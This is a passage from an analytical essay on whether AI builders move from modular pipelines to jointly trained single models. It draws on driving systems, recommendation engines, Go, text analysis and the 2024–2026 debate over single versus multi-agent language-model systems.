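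Hu and colleagues trained UniAD's perception to serve its learned planner, but a planner that had never been trained with that perception did better. In this case, joint training did not produce the best planner for UniAD's perception. The swap was possible only because UniAD still outputs objects, forecasts and road areas that a programmer can interpret. A network that went straight from pixels to steering would have had no such outputs for Look to use.

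The result has limits. Seven of the sixteen planners did worse than UniAD's. All sixteen collided less often per simulation step, but only the best two also completed more of the route. The others drove more slowly and completed less of it. UniAD also dates from 2023, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, higher than every textbook planner.

*DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested end-to-end models in a simulator that recreated 800 traffic scenes from 15 intersections in Beijing. UniAD completed 47% of its test drives successfully. VAD, a later jointly trained design, completed 35%, even though it had been closer to the human path in the open-loop test. A small network given only the car's own past movements completed 1%. Other vehicles in the simulator followed their recorded paths without reacting. Because all the models tested were end-to-end,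 the results don't show how such designs compare with a conventional pipeline.

### Tesla and Wayve

Tesla is the clearest commercial case of unification. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written C++ code with one neural network that turned camera input into driving commands. Understanding AI reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, said the company had preferred explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult".

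A driver behind a stopped delivery van has to weigh the wait against the risk of crossing the centre line, and the right choice depends on the view ahead, the traffic behind and how long the van is likely to stay. It is easier to collect examples of people handling this well than to specify how much each factor should count. That is a reason to learn the planner from data, which Tesla could have done while keeping perception separate. Training the two together needs a further justification, such as the information lost between perception and planning.

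The British company Wayve began with the idea of a single network. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said its first pitch to investors in 2017 contrasted this idea with the classical approach of dividing the problem into components and engineering most of them by hand. Wayve trains one model for the whole driving task and argues that such a model adapts more easily to new cities. Wayve and Tesla both appeal to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple designs trained on a larger scale often perform best in the end. Their argument is a forecast, so results from today's cars cannot confirm or refute it.

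Both systems may consist of more than a "single model". Wayve's diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI found no account of how it works, but Wayve has written about an emergency reflex that could draw on additional sensors. Nebot and Berrio Perez think Tesla's recent software may combine several models. Understanding AI suspects the two companies play down their modularity because investors like the contrast with Waymo.

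### Mobileye's case for separate subsystems

In 2016, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye made the opposing argument that engineers can multiply the failure rates of subsystems that fail nearly independently. In a car, one such subsystem might detect obstacles by camera and another by radar and lidar.

Joint training would make it harder to justify multiplying the failure rates of the camera and radar subsystems. A network that blends the two signals early may detect more obstacles than either subsystem alone, but a fault in the blended features can stop the whole system from detecting obstacles, and engineers no longer have two separate failure rates to multiply. Builders may therefore have to choose between a system with a lower error rate and one whose error rate they can demonstrate.

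### Waymo's jointly trained modules

Waymo's researchers built an experimental single-model system, EMMA, on Google's language model Gemini. It went directly from camera images to a planned path. They reported that it judged space poorly and needed too much computing power for use on the road. Dolgov told Understanding AI that such a design makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

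Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes three main networks in the system used in its commercial cars. A *sensor fusion encoder* quickly combines camera, lidar and radar signals and outputs both recognisable objects and learned numerical representations. A slower *vision-language model*, trained using Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the fast network may detect no obstruction, while the slower one can signal that the car should turn round. A *world decoder* uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory.

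During training, corrections pass from the decoder back through the other two networks. The three components are therefore trained jointly and their interfaces are learned, but each component has a different job. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo had made the general point in a March 2025 interview: "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." In his view, "end-to-end" names a training strategy, and a system trained that way can have any number of parts.

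Waymo's system also outputs objects and road layouts in a form that people and other programs can check. An engineer who knows what was in the scene can test whether the encoder found it. In the parked-car example, Waymo would give the planner the learned numbers and also report *z* so that testers could check it.

The models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" networks to imitate them. Its driving system, simulator and automatic assessor of driving now all come from the same base model, so Waymo has consolidated its system more than one would guess from the count of three networks.

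One part, a *validation layer*, remains outside the end-to-end system and checks every trajectory before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, describes this layer as AI-based. It compares each trajectory with physical limits and traffic law and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the separate layer "non-negotiable" for driverless operation at scale, but publishes no figures on how often it blocks a trajectory.

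A separate checker is appealing as a backup because it can catch dangerous plans that the driving network proposes. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous plan once in 100,000 decisions and the checker misses 1% of dangerous plans. If the two fail independently, a dangerous plan gets through once in ten million decisions. If they share blind spots, the checker may add almost nothing. Training the two together would tend to create shared blind spots, so a builder has a specific reason to keep the checker separate, whatever its veto implies about the goals of the whole system.

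In its August statement, Waymo nevertheless favours unification in most other respects. It writes that the industry's early systems, with separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, became "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. It now prefers fewer, larger models, in which data rather than engineers' assumptions determine what matters. Its reason has as much to do with maintenance as with accuracy, although easier maintenance is usually an argument for modules.

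### What the road records can show

Waymo has by far the longest driverless record of the three companies that run or plan such services with these designs. By its own figures, it had driven well over 100 million fully autonomous miles by December 2025 and more than 200 million by August 2026. In December 2025 it also claimed a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers.

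Even 200 million miles is a short record for judging fatal crashes. American drivers average roughly one per 100 million miles, so they would have about two over that distance. An equally safe system would still have none about 13.5% of the time (e⁻² ≈ 0.135). Serious injuries are more common, so the evidence about them is firmer. Some of the miles also predate the current design, because Waymo moved to larger models gradually.

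Tesla's driverless record is newer. The company started a robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, three months after Waymo began its service there. The pilot had a small fleet, a safety person in the passenger seat and staff who could monitor the cars remotely. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe strong early performance within the service area but give no crash rate. Human drivers supervise most use of Tesla's software and can prevent crashes it would have caused, so that use is a different test from driverless operation. Wayve had no comparable driverless service at the end of 2025, when Understanding AI described it as still preparing to commercialise its technology.

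A lower crash rate for Waymo than for Tesla would not show that three networks and a checker are safer than one network. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar, use HD maps and operate in areas that the company expands step by step. Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone, partly to save money. Nebot and Berrio Perez put the hardware cost of a Waymo vehicle at about ten times that of a comparable Tesla. Any of these differences, or more cautious driving, could explain a gap in crash rates.

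To isolate the effect of the design, someone would have to run both kinds of software in the same cars, with the same sensors and maps, on the same roads. Waymo has come closest to doing this. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that the company had found pure end-to-end systems unable "to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate", but he gave no measurements. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would favour a company with years of testing behind it.

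Waymo wanted to stress its distance from Tesla and Wayve, which makes its case against single networks less persuasive. It therefore had little reason to advertise that it trains its main networks end to end and has abandoned most of its small modules, so its move towards joint training is stronger evidence. Together with Tesla's rewrite and Wayve's founding design, this is good evidence that leading builders have moved towards joint training. It is much weaker evidence that they are converging on a single model, because Waymo wants a few large components and an independent check, while Tesla and Wayve are betting on one network. As Anguelov put it, "there is no consensus yet if it should be one component."

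## How far these cases support a general rule

Premise 1 is only that builders replaced pipelines in several fields, which is true of the usual examples: speech recognition, translation and driving. To infer a general tendency, we would also need to know how many other fields kept their pipelines. Writers who look for fields that changed can find three good examples whether 20% or 90% of all fields changed, so these three do not help us choose between those figures.

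### Drawing a fair sample

A fair sample would start from a list that someone could have written before knowing the outcome, such as every language or vision task with a yearly public competition in 2012. A researcher would draw twenty tasks at random and keep any that people have since abandoned. For each task, they would record whether builders now use learned interfaces, joint training or a single network, when they made each change, and whether they later split the system again.

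Even this would give only a rough answer. If builders had unified twelve of the twenty, the 95% confidence interval for the share across the whole list would run from about 39% to 78%. The published record is also biased, because a company that tries to merge its stages and fails has little reason to write a paper about it.

The cases below are not a random sample either, but they include some that a person collecting examples of unification would leave out.

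### Recommendation systems

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has to choose a few videos for each user from a catalogue on the scale of a billion, in under half a second. At a tenth of a millisecond per video, one processor would need about 28 hours to score a billion. Builders therefore use a cascade, in which a lightweight retrieval model picks out thousands of candidates, a pre-ranking model cuts them to hundreds, and a more detailed model ranks those. Such cascades remained in use through a decade in which neural networks took over the individual stages.

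*OneRec* (Deng, Wang et al., 2025) describes a single generative model that replaced Kuaishou's cascade and raised watch time by 1.6%. The model uses a method, published by 2023, in which a network generates an item's code instead of scoring every item. In Kuaishou's version, a separately built program gives each video three codes, from coarse to fine, each with 8,192 possible values. The network takes in the user's history and outputs three codes, much as a language model outputs words. Reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to output videos that a separate reward model scores highly.

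The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) gives headline gains of 0.54% in time spent in the main Kuaishou app and 1.24% in Kuaishou Lite, a lighter version, but its detailed results are less favorable to the single network.

| Change in time spent in the app | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Generative model alone, against the existing system | +0.01% | +0.06% |
| Generative model plus a reward model that selects from its output, against the existing system | +0.54% | +1.24% |
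| The same pair, against the old cascade with caching switched off | +0.20% | +0.55% |

On its own, OneRec's generative model tied with Kuaishou's old cascade, though users gave 2.00% fewer likes in the main app. The gain appeared when a second model chose among the first one's suggestions, which made the system a small cascade again. Part of that gain came from replacing cached results, because at busy times Kuaishou had been showing people results saved from their earlier requests, while OneRec computed new ones. When the old cascade also computed every request afresh, OneRec's lead fell by more than half but stayed above 0.1%, the change that Kuaishou treats as significant.

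Cost may have been a better reason to switch than recommendation quality. Kuaishou put OneRec's operating expenses at 10.6% of a traditional pipeline's. The old system used more than half of its serving resources for communication and storage, and its ranking model used only 4.6% of the chips' computing capacity in training, compared with 23.7% for OneRec. A company might well unify its system for those savings even if the recommendations were no better.

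In Kuaishou's local-services business, which sells things like restaurant vouchers, the new design did much better and took over all the traffic. The technical report gives a 21.01% rise in sales value and a 17.89% rise in orders. *OneLoc* (2025) gives 21.016% and 17.891%, so the two papers probably describe the same experiment and should count as one result. *UniRec* (2026) offers independent support from the shopping platform Shopee, reporting 5.60% higher sales than a multi-stage system and a response time of 110 milliseconds instead of 266.

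Kuaishou has since added parts to its recommendation system. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a slower reasoning model working alongside the real-time one, and the two together earned more than either alone. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that at Kwai Brazil, the generative model supplies candidates to separate ranking and re-ranking stages. Engineers there added output networks for watch time, sharing and new videos to the general one, and usage rose 0.37%. *DIRECTOR* (2026) shows that Kuaishou's main app also still had a separate re-ranking stage, in which several generators propose lists and an evaluator picks one.

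ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, partly unified its shopping recommendation system. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) keeps retrieval, pre-ranking and ranking as stages but trains all three as one network, which encodes the user's history once and shares the result. ByteDance kept the stages because ranking depends on detailed information about each candidate. The new system raised sales per user by 9.74% and handled 3.2 times as many requests on the same hardware.

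### Go and text analysis

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a search program with several networks. One proposed moves, another estimated who was winning, and a small, fast model played positions out to the end. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, had one network that both proposed moves and estimated who was winning. It learned entirely from games against itself. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi two months later.

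DeepMind kept the search in AlphaGo Zero. On the Elo scale used in chess, it rated the system at 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it, slightly below the first version of AlphaGo. So the best-known example of simplification in AI still relied on a hand-written procedure for looking ahead. Go also met all three conditions that favour joint training, since every game has an exact result, a computer can generate as many games as needed, and bad moves harm nobody.

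Text analysis changed more slowly. In the 2000s, a typical program used separate modules to split a sentence into words, label them as nouns or verbs, work out the grammar, and then identify names or relationships. In 2008 Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston trained one network on several of these steps at once, but pipelines remained normal for another decade. Google's BERT (2018) displaced most of them. Google trained it to fill in missing words in ordinary text, and engineers could then add an output layer and adjust the whole network for one task.

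That last adjustment is joint training, but BERT's advantage over earlier networks came largely from the plain text it had learned from beforehand. BERT also retained something of the old steps. In 2019 Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick found that information about word classes, grammar and meaning became available in its layers in roughly the order of the old pipeline. Most language models also still use one separately built module, the tokeniser, which cuts text into fragments.

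### Where builders kept stages or added them

Web search engines use neural networks in several places, but their builders have kept the main stages separate. One program collects pages, another indexes them, a fast method finds candidates, and models that need more computation rank those candidates. An engine can add a new page to its index without retraining any model, which would not be possible if a network stored the web in its weights. Since 2024, Google has also had another stage after ranking, in which a language model writes summaries.

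With language models, builders started with a single model and turned it into a composite system, which is the reverse of premise 1. A model that answers only from its weights has no information about events after its training and cannot point to a source. In 2020 Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, in which a retriever finds passages and a language model uses them to generate an answer. They trained the language model together with the part of the retriever that handles questions, but kept the index of passages fixed. Many later products skip joint training and connect a ready-made search tool to a ready-made language model.

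### What joint training contributes by itself

Builders who unified a system usually changed other things at the same time. They replaced hand-written rules with neural networks, collected more data, bought faster chips, or wanted fewer teams maintaining fewer models. Any of these could explain an improvement. For instance, neural networks had halved the error rates of speech pipelines before anyone replaced the pipelines with unified systems.

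To isolate joint training, an experimenter has to keep the networks, the data, the computing budget and the effort spent on tuning the same, and vary only how errors correct the parts. *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (2019) does this with a dial. Its systems average the answers of several small networks, and the training loss is

L = λ × (error of the averaged answer) + (1 − λ) × (average error of the separate networks).

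The parameter λ sets how far the networks are trained jointly. At λ = 0 each network learns independently, and at λ = 1 only their combined answer counts. Every system had about 815,000 weights, arranged in configurations from one large network to 256 tiny ones. An intermediate λ sometimes worked best, and full joint training failed when the individual networks were large. The networks worked side by side to classify small pictures of clothing, so the result does not transfer directly to systems whose components run in a chain.

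In a comparison closer to a working pipeline, ByteDance trained its three recommendation stages both separately and together, with the same architecture, number of weights, data and objectives. The table shows the relative improvement from joint training over separate training. The retrieval measure is how often the first suggestion matched the item in the user's record, and the ranking measure is how well the model ordered items by whether each user would click on them.

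| | Two ranking stages together | All three, but retrieval errors cannot change the shared part | All three fully together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | – | +7.63% | +15.44% |
| Pre-ranking | +0.17% | +0.19% | +0.28% |
| Ranking | +0.21% | +0.21% | +0.31% |

Every stage in *OneTrans-V2* improved, and retrieval improved a great deal. This is some of the clearest support for joint training in any of the fields discussed so far, but it supports a slightly different idea from premise 2. Each stage keeps its own loss, and no stage's error passes back through another stage's output. The stages share only the part that encodes the user's history, which now learns from three kinds of feedback instead of one. The gain could therefore come from the extra supervision alone, without correcting any mismatched measures.

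An older technique also mattered more than joint training for the pre-ranking stage. ByteDance trains that stage partly to copy the ranking stage's scores, and removing this from the joint system lowered its score by 0.97%, more than three times the gain from joint training. Engineers can also use this technique with two separately trained models, as ByteDance did. The comparison also cannot explain most of the 9.74% rise in sales, because the network ByteDance deployed did 2.4 times as much computation per request as the old cascade.

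DeepMind ran a similar test with AlphaGo Zero. It trained four networks on the same fixed set of games, varying whether the move and winner estimates were separate or combined and whether the layers used an older or a newer design. Combining the estimates added about 600 Elo points, enough to expect the combined version to win 97% of games against the separate one. The newer layers added about as much. Part of the gain from combining came from speed, because running one network takes less computation than running two, which let the search examine more positions in the same time.

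Other experiments favour separate training. *Provable Hierarchical Lifelong Learning with a Sketch-based Modular Architecture* (2021) compares modular and end-to-end systems on reading five handwritten digits at once. After the same number of training steps on that task, the modular system was right 92.0% of the time and the end-to-end one 74.5%. The modular system also had the benefit of easier examples, because it could reuse what it had learned on simpler tasks. *Training Deep Architectures Without End-to-End Backpropagation* (Duan and Príncipe, 2021) surveys methods that divide a network into blocks and train each one separately. Some of these methods match or beat ordinary joint training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The blocks have mathematically chosen local objectives, which engineers building a parser would not normally have. If such objectives became easy to find,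 the case for joint training would weaken.

The controlled evidence makes it likely that joint training helps when the parts do related tasks. The size of the benefit varies from a fraction of a percent to a decisive lead, and in several fields lower running costs or better use of plain text may have mattered more.

### When industries take products apart

Economists have studied the same choice in computers, bicycles and household appliances, where products often move towards modularity. Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark explained the value of modules in *Design Rules* (2000) by treating each one as an option. Suppose a redesign changes a product's value by a random amount that averages zero and has standard deviation σ, and the maker keeps the redesign only if it is better. The expected gain is about 0.4σ. Now split the product into *n* independent modules, each with standard deviation σ/√n,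 and let the maker accept or reject each new module on its own merits. The expected gain becomes

n × 0.4 × σ/√n = 0.4σ√n,

so four modules double it. In a thought experiment based on IBM's System/360 computers, where designers could also try several versions of each module, Baldwin and Clark found that a modular system could be worth 25 times as much as an integrated one.

The result holds only if improvements to separate modules add up. With learned modules they often don't, as Wu and colleagues found when a better distance model made a car's pedestrian detector worse. But the option to replace a module is valuable when someone else keeps producing better ones, as developers of language models do for speech translation pipelines. The theory has a serious weakness as a forecasting tool because, as Baldwin later acknowledged, practitioners could not find a way to estimate σ.

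Schilling argues in *Toward a General Modular Systems Theory* (2000) that modularity is a matter of degree and that systems can become more or less modular. Varied customers and suppliers favour modularity because there is more to gain from mixing and matching parts. Synergistic specificity, her term for the extra performance that parts achieve when they are designed for each other, favours integration. Fast technical change and strong competition speed up movement in whichever direction the balance favours. In AI, the information that a learned interface preserves between parts is a form of synergistic specificity. A company like Waymo, which builds every part for one purpose, should unify more than a company that sells voice agents to a thousand businesses with different needs.

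The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* calls an interface interdependent if engineers cannot create one part independently of the other. According to Clayton Christensen's theory, integrated products win while performance falls short of what customers need, and once it is good enough, modular products win on price and flexibility, as Windows computers did against Apple's. Every's *Disrupting Disruption Pt. 2* objects that performance may never be good enough for many customers. That could well be true of robotaxis or the hardest uses of language models, while dictation may already be good enough.

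The AI record only partly fits Christensen's theory. Speech, translation and driving went from modules to integration, the opposite of the order he predicts, probably because nobody knew at first how to build the integrated version. Kuaishou's integrated system also cost less, whereas Christensen expects customers to turn to modules to save money. Ordinary industries can also move back from modules to integration. *The Power of Integrality* (Fixson and Park, 2008) describes how Shimano turned a competitive market into a near-monopoly by making its product less modular, with bicycle gears, chains and shifters that worked best as a set.

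### The cases compared

Each lag in the table is the time from a first working design to adoption by a leading builder. The lags are only roughly comparable, because the first driving network did little more than follow a road.

| Field | What builders unified | Lag | What stayed separate or came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Acoustic model and pronunciation dictionary | 11–17 years | Language models trained on text; help with names |
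| Text translation | The whole phrase-based system | 2 years | Quality estimation and correction steps |
| Speech translation | Recogniser and translator, in some systems | No general switch after 9 years | Pipelines, which still won in 2025 |
| Driving | Perception, prediction and planning | 35 years | Waymo's three networks and outside checker |
| Recommendation | Retrieval and ranking, in some services | 2 years | Item codes, reward model, re-ranking |
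| Go | Move and winner networks | Under 2 years | Search |
| Text analysis | Word labelling, grammar and later steps | 10 years | Tokeniser |
| Web search | Little across the main stages | – | Index, retrieval and ranking |
| Retrieval for language models | Question encoder and writer, in early research | – | Search tool and language model |

Most of the table fits a narrow rule. When one builder controls neighbouring learned parts, can score the final result and has plenty of examples of the whole task, that builder usually ends up training the parts together and letting training determine what they exchange. Builders tend to keep a part separate if it has to change on its own schedule, comes from another supplier, looks things up in a large store, or checks the other parts. The table does not support the broader rule that builders end up with one network. Kuaishou's surviving re-ranking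 stage is the hardest case to reconcile with the narrower rule, because the company controls everything and has plenty of data.

The narrow and broad rules differ on speech translation. Under the narrow rule, direct models should overtake pipelines as paired recordings become plentiful, but only if builders no longer gain more by plugging in the latest text model. The rules also differ on AI agents, because companies that build agents on a rented language model often don't control the parts they would have to train together.

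## The dispute over one agent or several, 2024–2026

Builders of AI agents can divide a task among several agents without training anything. They give copies of one general-purpose language model different written instructions, and the copies send each other text. A group like this may contain only one network, so its builders are dividing the *context*, the text that a model works from when it produces its next words. An agent's context includes its instructions, the user's request and a record of its work so far. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Engineers measure this limit, the *context window*, in tokens, or word fragments. From 2024 to 2026, builders disagreed about when dividing the context was worth the trouble.

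### How a group of agents works

In a common design, an *orchestrator* divides a task among *subagents*, which do their parts and report back. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how this works in the Research feature of Claude, the company's AI assistant.

1. The orchestrator plans how to answer the user's question. It saves the plan outside its context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
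2. It writes a task for each subagent, with an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. It starts three to five subagents at once.
3. Each subagent searches in its own context, evaluates what it finds, adjusts its next search and sends back a condensed account.
4. The orchestrator combines these accounts and either starts more subagents or stops.
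5. A separate citation agent matches the claims in the report to passages in the sources.

A pipeline's designers fix its interfaces in advance, whereas this orchestrator writes a new one for every task. It can still leave out something a subagent needs. In early versions, its instructions could be as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The early system also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic's engineers responded by adding rules about effort to the instructions, such as one agent for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

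The subagents could not coordinate with each other, and the orchestrator could not redirect them while they worked. It waited for the whole batch to finish, so one slow search could delay everything.

### What the frameworks offered

Developers can write such a system themselves or start from a framework, which is ready-made code for defining agents and passing messages between them. In *AutoGen*, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) described a framework from Microsoft Research and several universities in which a language model, a program or a person can run any agent. In a simple case, one agent writes code, another runs it and replies with the result or the error message, and they repeat this until the work is done. In a group chat, a manager program chooses which agent speaks next. Wu, Bansal and colleagues argued that one model can do many different things when given different instructions,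 so agents with different instructions can combine those abilities by conversing.

In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) modelled their framework on a software company with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. They worried that agents conversing freely would distort information as they passed it on, or drift into small talk. Their agents therefore pass on documents in set formats, such as a list of requirements or a plan of the program's files. The documents go into a shared pool, and each agent takes the kinds its role needs. This arrangement is close to an old-fashioned pipeline, with interfaces that people designed.

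In its developers' tests, MetaGPT wrote a correct program on the first attempt for 85.9% of the exercises in one standard set and 87.7% in another. Hong and colleagues credit 5.4 percentage points of the second figure to having the engineer agent run and correct its code, which a single agent could also do.

OpenAI's Swarm was smaller than either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces experimental multi-agent framework "Swarm"*, its basic elements were *routines*, which are sets of instructions and tools, and *handoffs*, which pass the conversation to another agent. OpenAI presented Swarm as an experiment and told developers not to use it in finished products.

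Both companies later replaced these frameworks. OpenAI directs Swarm users to its Agents SDK, according to a notice reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. VentureBeat reported that Microsoft would keep fixing AutoGen but add no new features. AutoGen's successor still supports groups of agents, which developers can run in sequence, in parallel or in a group chat (Microsoft, 2026).

### The case for composites in 2024

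The computer scientist Matei Zaharia and colleagues argued in 2024 that the field was moving from single models to "compound AI systems". *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarises their claim that builders were increasingly getting the best results by combining several models, search tools and other programs.

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, including Zaharia, 2024) gives two examples from Google. Gemini Ultra achieved the best result of its time on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by answering each question 32 times and taking the most common answer. AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million candidate programs for each coding-contest problem, filtered them, and matched the 85th percentile of human competitors.

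However, Chen and colleagues found that making more calls to a model can also lower its score. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. With one attempt per question, it scores 60%. If it takes the majority answer from five attempts, it gets about 94% of the first half right and 32% of the second, for an average of 63%. With a very large number of attempts, it is always right on the first half and always wrong on the second, so its score falls to 50%. Chen and colleagues observed this rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on real test questions.

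Composite systems can also be cheaper. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes an object-detection system that came within 3.3 percentage points of a single-model baseline while cutting delay by 60% and cost by 71%. A question-answering system kept 97% of the single model's accuracy at 27% lower cost. These are the developers' own figures, but such savings might lead a company to keep a composite system even if one large model were more accurate. At Kuaishou, however, the unified recommender was cheaper.

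In December 2024, Anthropic's *Building effective agents* advised developers to find the simplest solution that worked and to add complexity only when it demonstrably improved the results. It said one well-prepared call to a model was enough for many applications, and warned that frameworks can hide what the model receives and make it tempting to add unnecessary complexity. But it recommended a composite system, an orchestrator with workers, for complex tasks whose steps nobody can predict, such as those in coding products that change many files at once.

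### Cognition's argument for one agent

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against that kind of design on 12 June 2025. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, co-founder Walden Yan (2025) described an orchestrator building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The first mistakenly builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine the mismatched parts.

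Yan's first principle was to share the full record of what each agent has done, as well as individual messages. He thought it was not enough to give each subagent the user's original request, because in a real product the user has usually said several things, and the orchestrator has read files and made choices before dividing the work. Any of those details may affect what a subtask means.

Even with that record, two subagents working at the same time cannot see each other's choices. One may draw a cartoon background and the other a realistic bird, even though both followed their instructions. Yan's second principle was that actions carry implicit decisions and conflicting decisions produce bad results. In ordinary software, such decisions include how to name things and how to handle a form the user leaves blank.

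The simplest design that satisfies both principles is a *single-threaded agent*, which takes actions one at a time and keeps one continuous record. It works more slowly than a group of agents could, and on long tasks its record outgrows the context window. Cognition trained a smaller model to compress the record into key decisions and events, but Yan said this compression was hard to get right.

People on a team settle conflicting decisions by talking, but Yan thought that agents doing the same in 2025 would not be much more reliable than a single agent working alone. He expected the ability to arrive without special effort as builders made single agents better at communicating with people, so his objection was partly to the models of the time. He supported it with examples and Cognition's experience, but no measurements.

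Yan did allow subagents that only answer questions. At the time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used them to investigate a program while the main agent waited, then received the answer without filling its context with everything the subagent had read. In an interview for jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, Yan said a system with such parts should still feel to its user like "one continuous decision maker".

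### How one model took over the editing of code

Yan also described a small composite system that builders had already replaced. In 2024 many language models could work out how to change a program but often failed to write the change in the required format. One standard format, the *diff*, lists the lines to remove and add. *Building effective agents* points out that a model writing a diff must state how many lines are changing before it writes the new code.

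Builders worked around this by having a large model describe the change in ordinary language, with some code, and a small "edit apply" model rewrite the whole file to match. According to jxnl.co, Devin and the code editors Cursor and Windsurf all worked this way. The small model's job looked simple because the large model had already specified the change.

But the description could be ambiguous. Suppose a file has one function that saves a customer's name and another that saves a company's name, and the large model writes "reject the name if it is blank". The large model has read the conversation and means the customer's name. The small model has only the description and the file, so it may change the wrong function. Yan reports that very slight ambiguities led small models to make wrong edits. He wrote that by June 2025 a single model more often decided on the change and made it in one action.

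In this case, builders removed an interface and went from two networks to one. The change took about a year, much less than in speech recognition. It fits premise 1 if that premise is about builders using fewer networks, and the errors at the interface are the kind premise 2 would predict. But Yan's account does not involve training the two models together. Large models had been bad at making edits, and once they could make them without help, builders had less need for the small model.

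The case also suggests that parts of an agent system are likely to disappear if they compensate for a model's weakness. The small model compensated for a weakness in the large one, so an improvement in that skill could make it redundant. A part that supplies something else, such as an independent check or up-to-date documents, would not become redundant in the same way. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the related suggestion that innovations in compound systems can be early indicators of what frontier models will later be able to do.

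### Anthropic's case for several agents

Anthropic published its account of the Research feature on 13 June 2025, one day after Yan's post. Its main claim was that a group of agents, with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. Anthropic did not publish the test or the two scores. If the figure is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 40% to about 76%, for example. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group divided the companies among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched for the answers one at a time and failed.

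Searching suits this design because the subtasks hardly affect each other. A subagent that looks up one company's board makes no decision that another subagent has to match. Each subagent can also read far more than it reports, so together they can go through more text than would fit in one context window. Anthropic says that running subagents and their searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions.

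The group also used far more computation. In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a group uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says groups succeed mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use accounted for 80% of the variation in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together accounted for 95%.

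If groups of agents do better mainly because they use more tokens, a single agent with the same token budget might do as well, at least until it fills its context window. Anthropic does not say that it gave the single agent an equal budget in the test that produced the 90.2% figure. The result therefore shows that the whole product improved, but not how much of the gain came from dividing the work. Later comparisons that matched compute set out to isolate that effect. Anthropic also found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved performance by more than the gain from doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget, so a builder may sometimes do better by waiting for the next model than by adding agents.

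Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than the timing suggests. Anthropic warned that groups of agents were a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and it said that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. It had also found that information was lost between agents. One of its remedies was to have subagents save finished work as files and send the orchestrator only a reference, so that no agent had to restate the contents.

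### Cognition changes its advice

Ten months later, Cognition was using several agents together in its own product. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still rejected having many agents write code in parallel, but recommended designs in which one agent writes and others advise or review. Models had become better at using tools and at summarising their context for others. Customers had also pushed in this direction. Cognition says that use of Devin among its largest corporate customers grew about eightfold in six months, and people with many agents needed help managing them and checking their work.

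In the most successful pattern, Devin writes a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to a program, and a separate agent reviews it. By Cognition's count, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per request, about 58% of them severe. The two agents then go back and forth to resolve most of the bugs before a person looks at the code.

The reviewer worked best when it shared no context with the agent that wrote the code. This is in tension with Yan's earlier principle that agents should share everything. He gave two reasons for the result. First, a model tends to make worse decisions as its context grows, and the writing agent may have spent hours collecting instructions, files and error messages. The reviewer starts with only the changes and looks up whatever else it needs. Second, the reviewer has to reason backwards from the code, so it may question something the user wrongly asked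 for, such as an insecure way of storing passwords.

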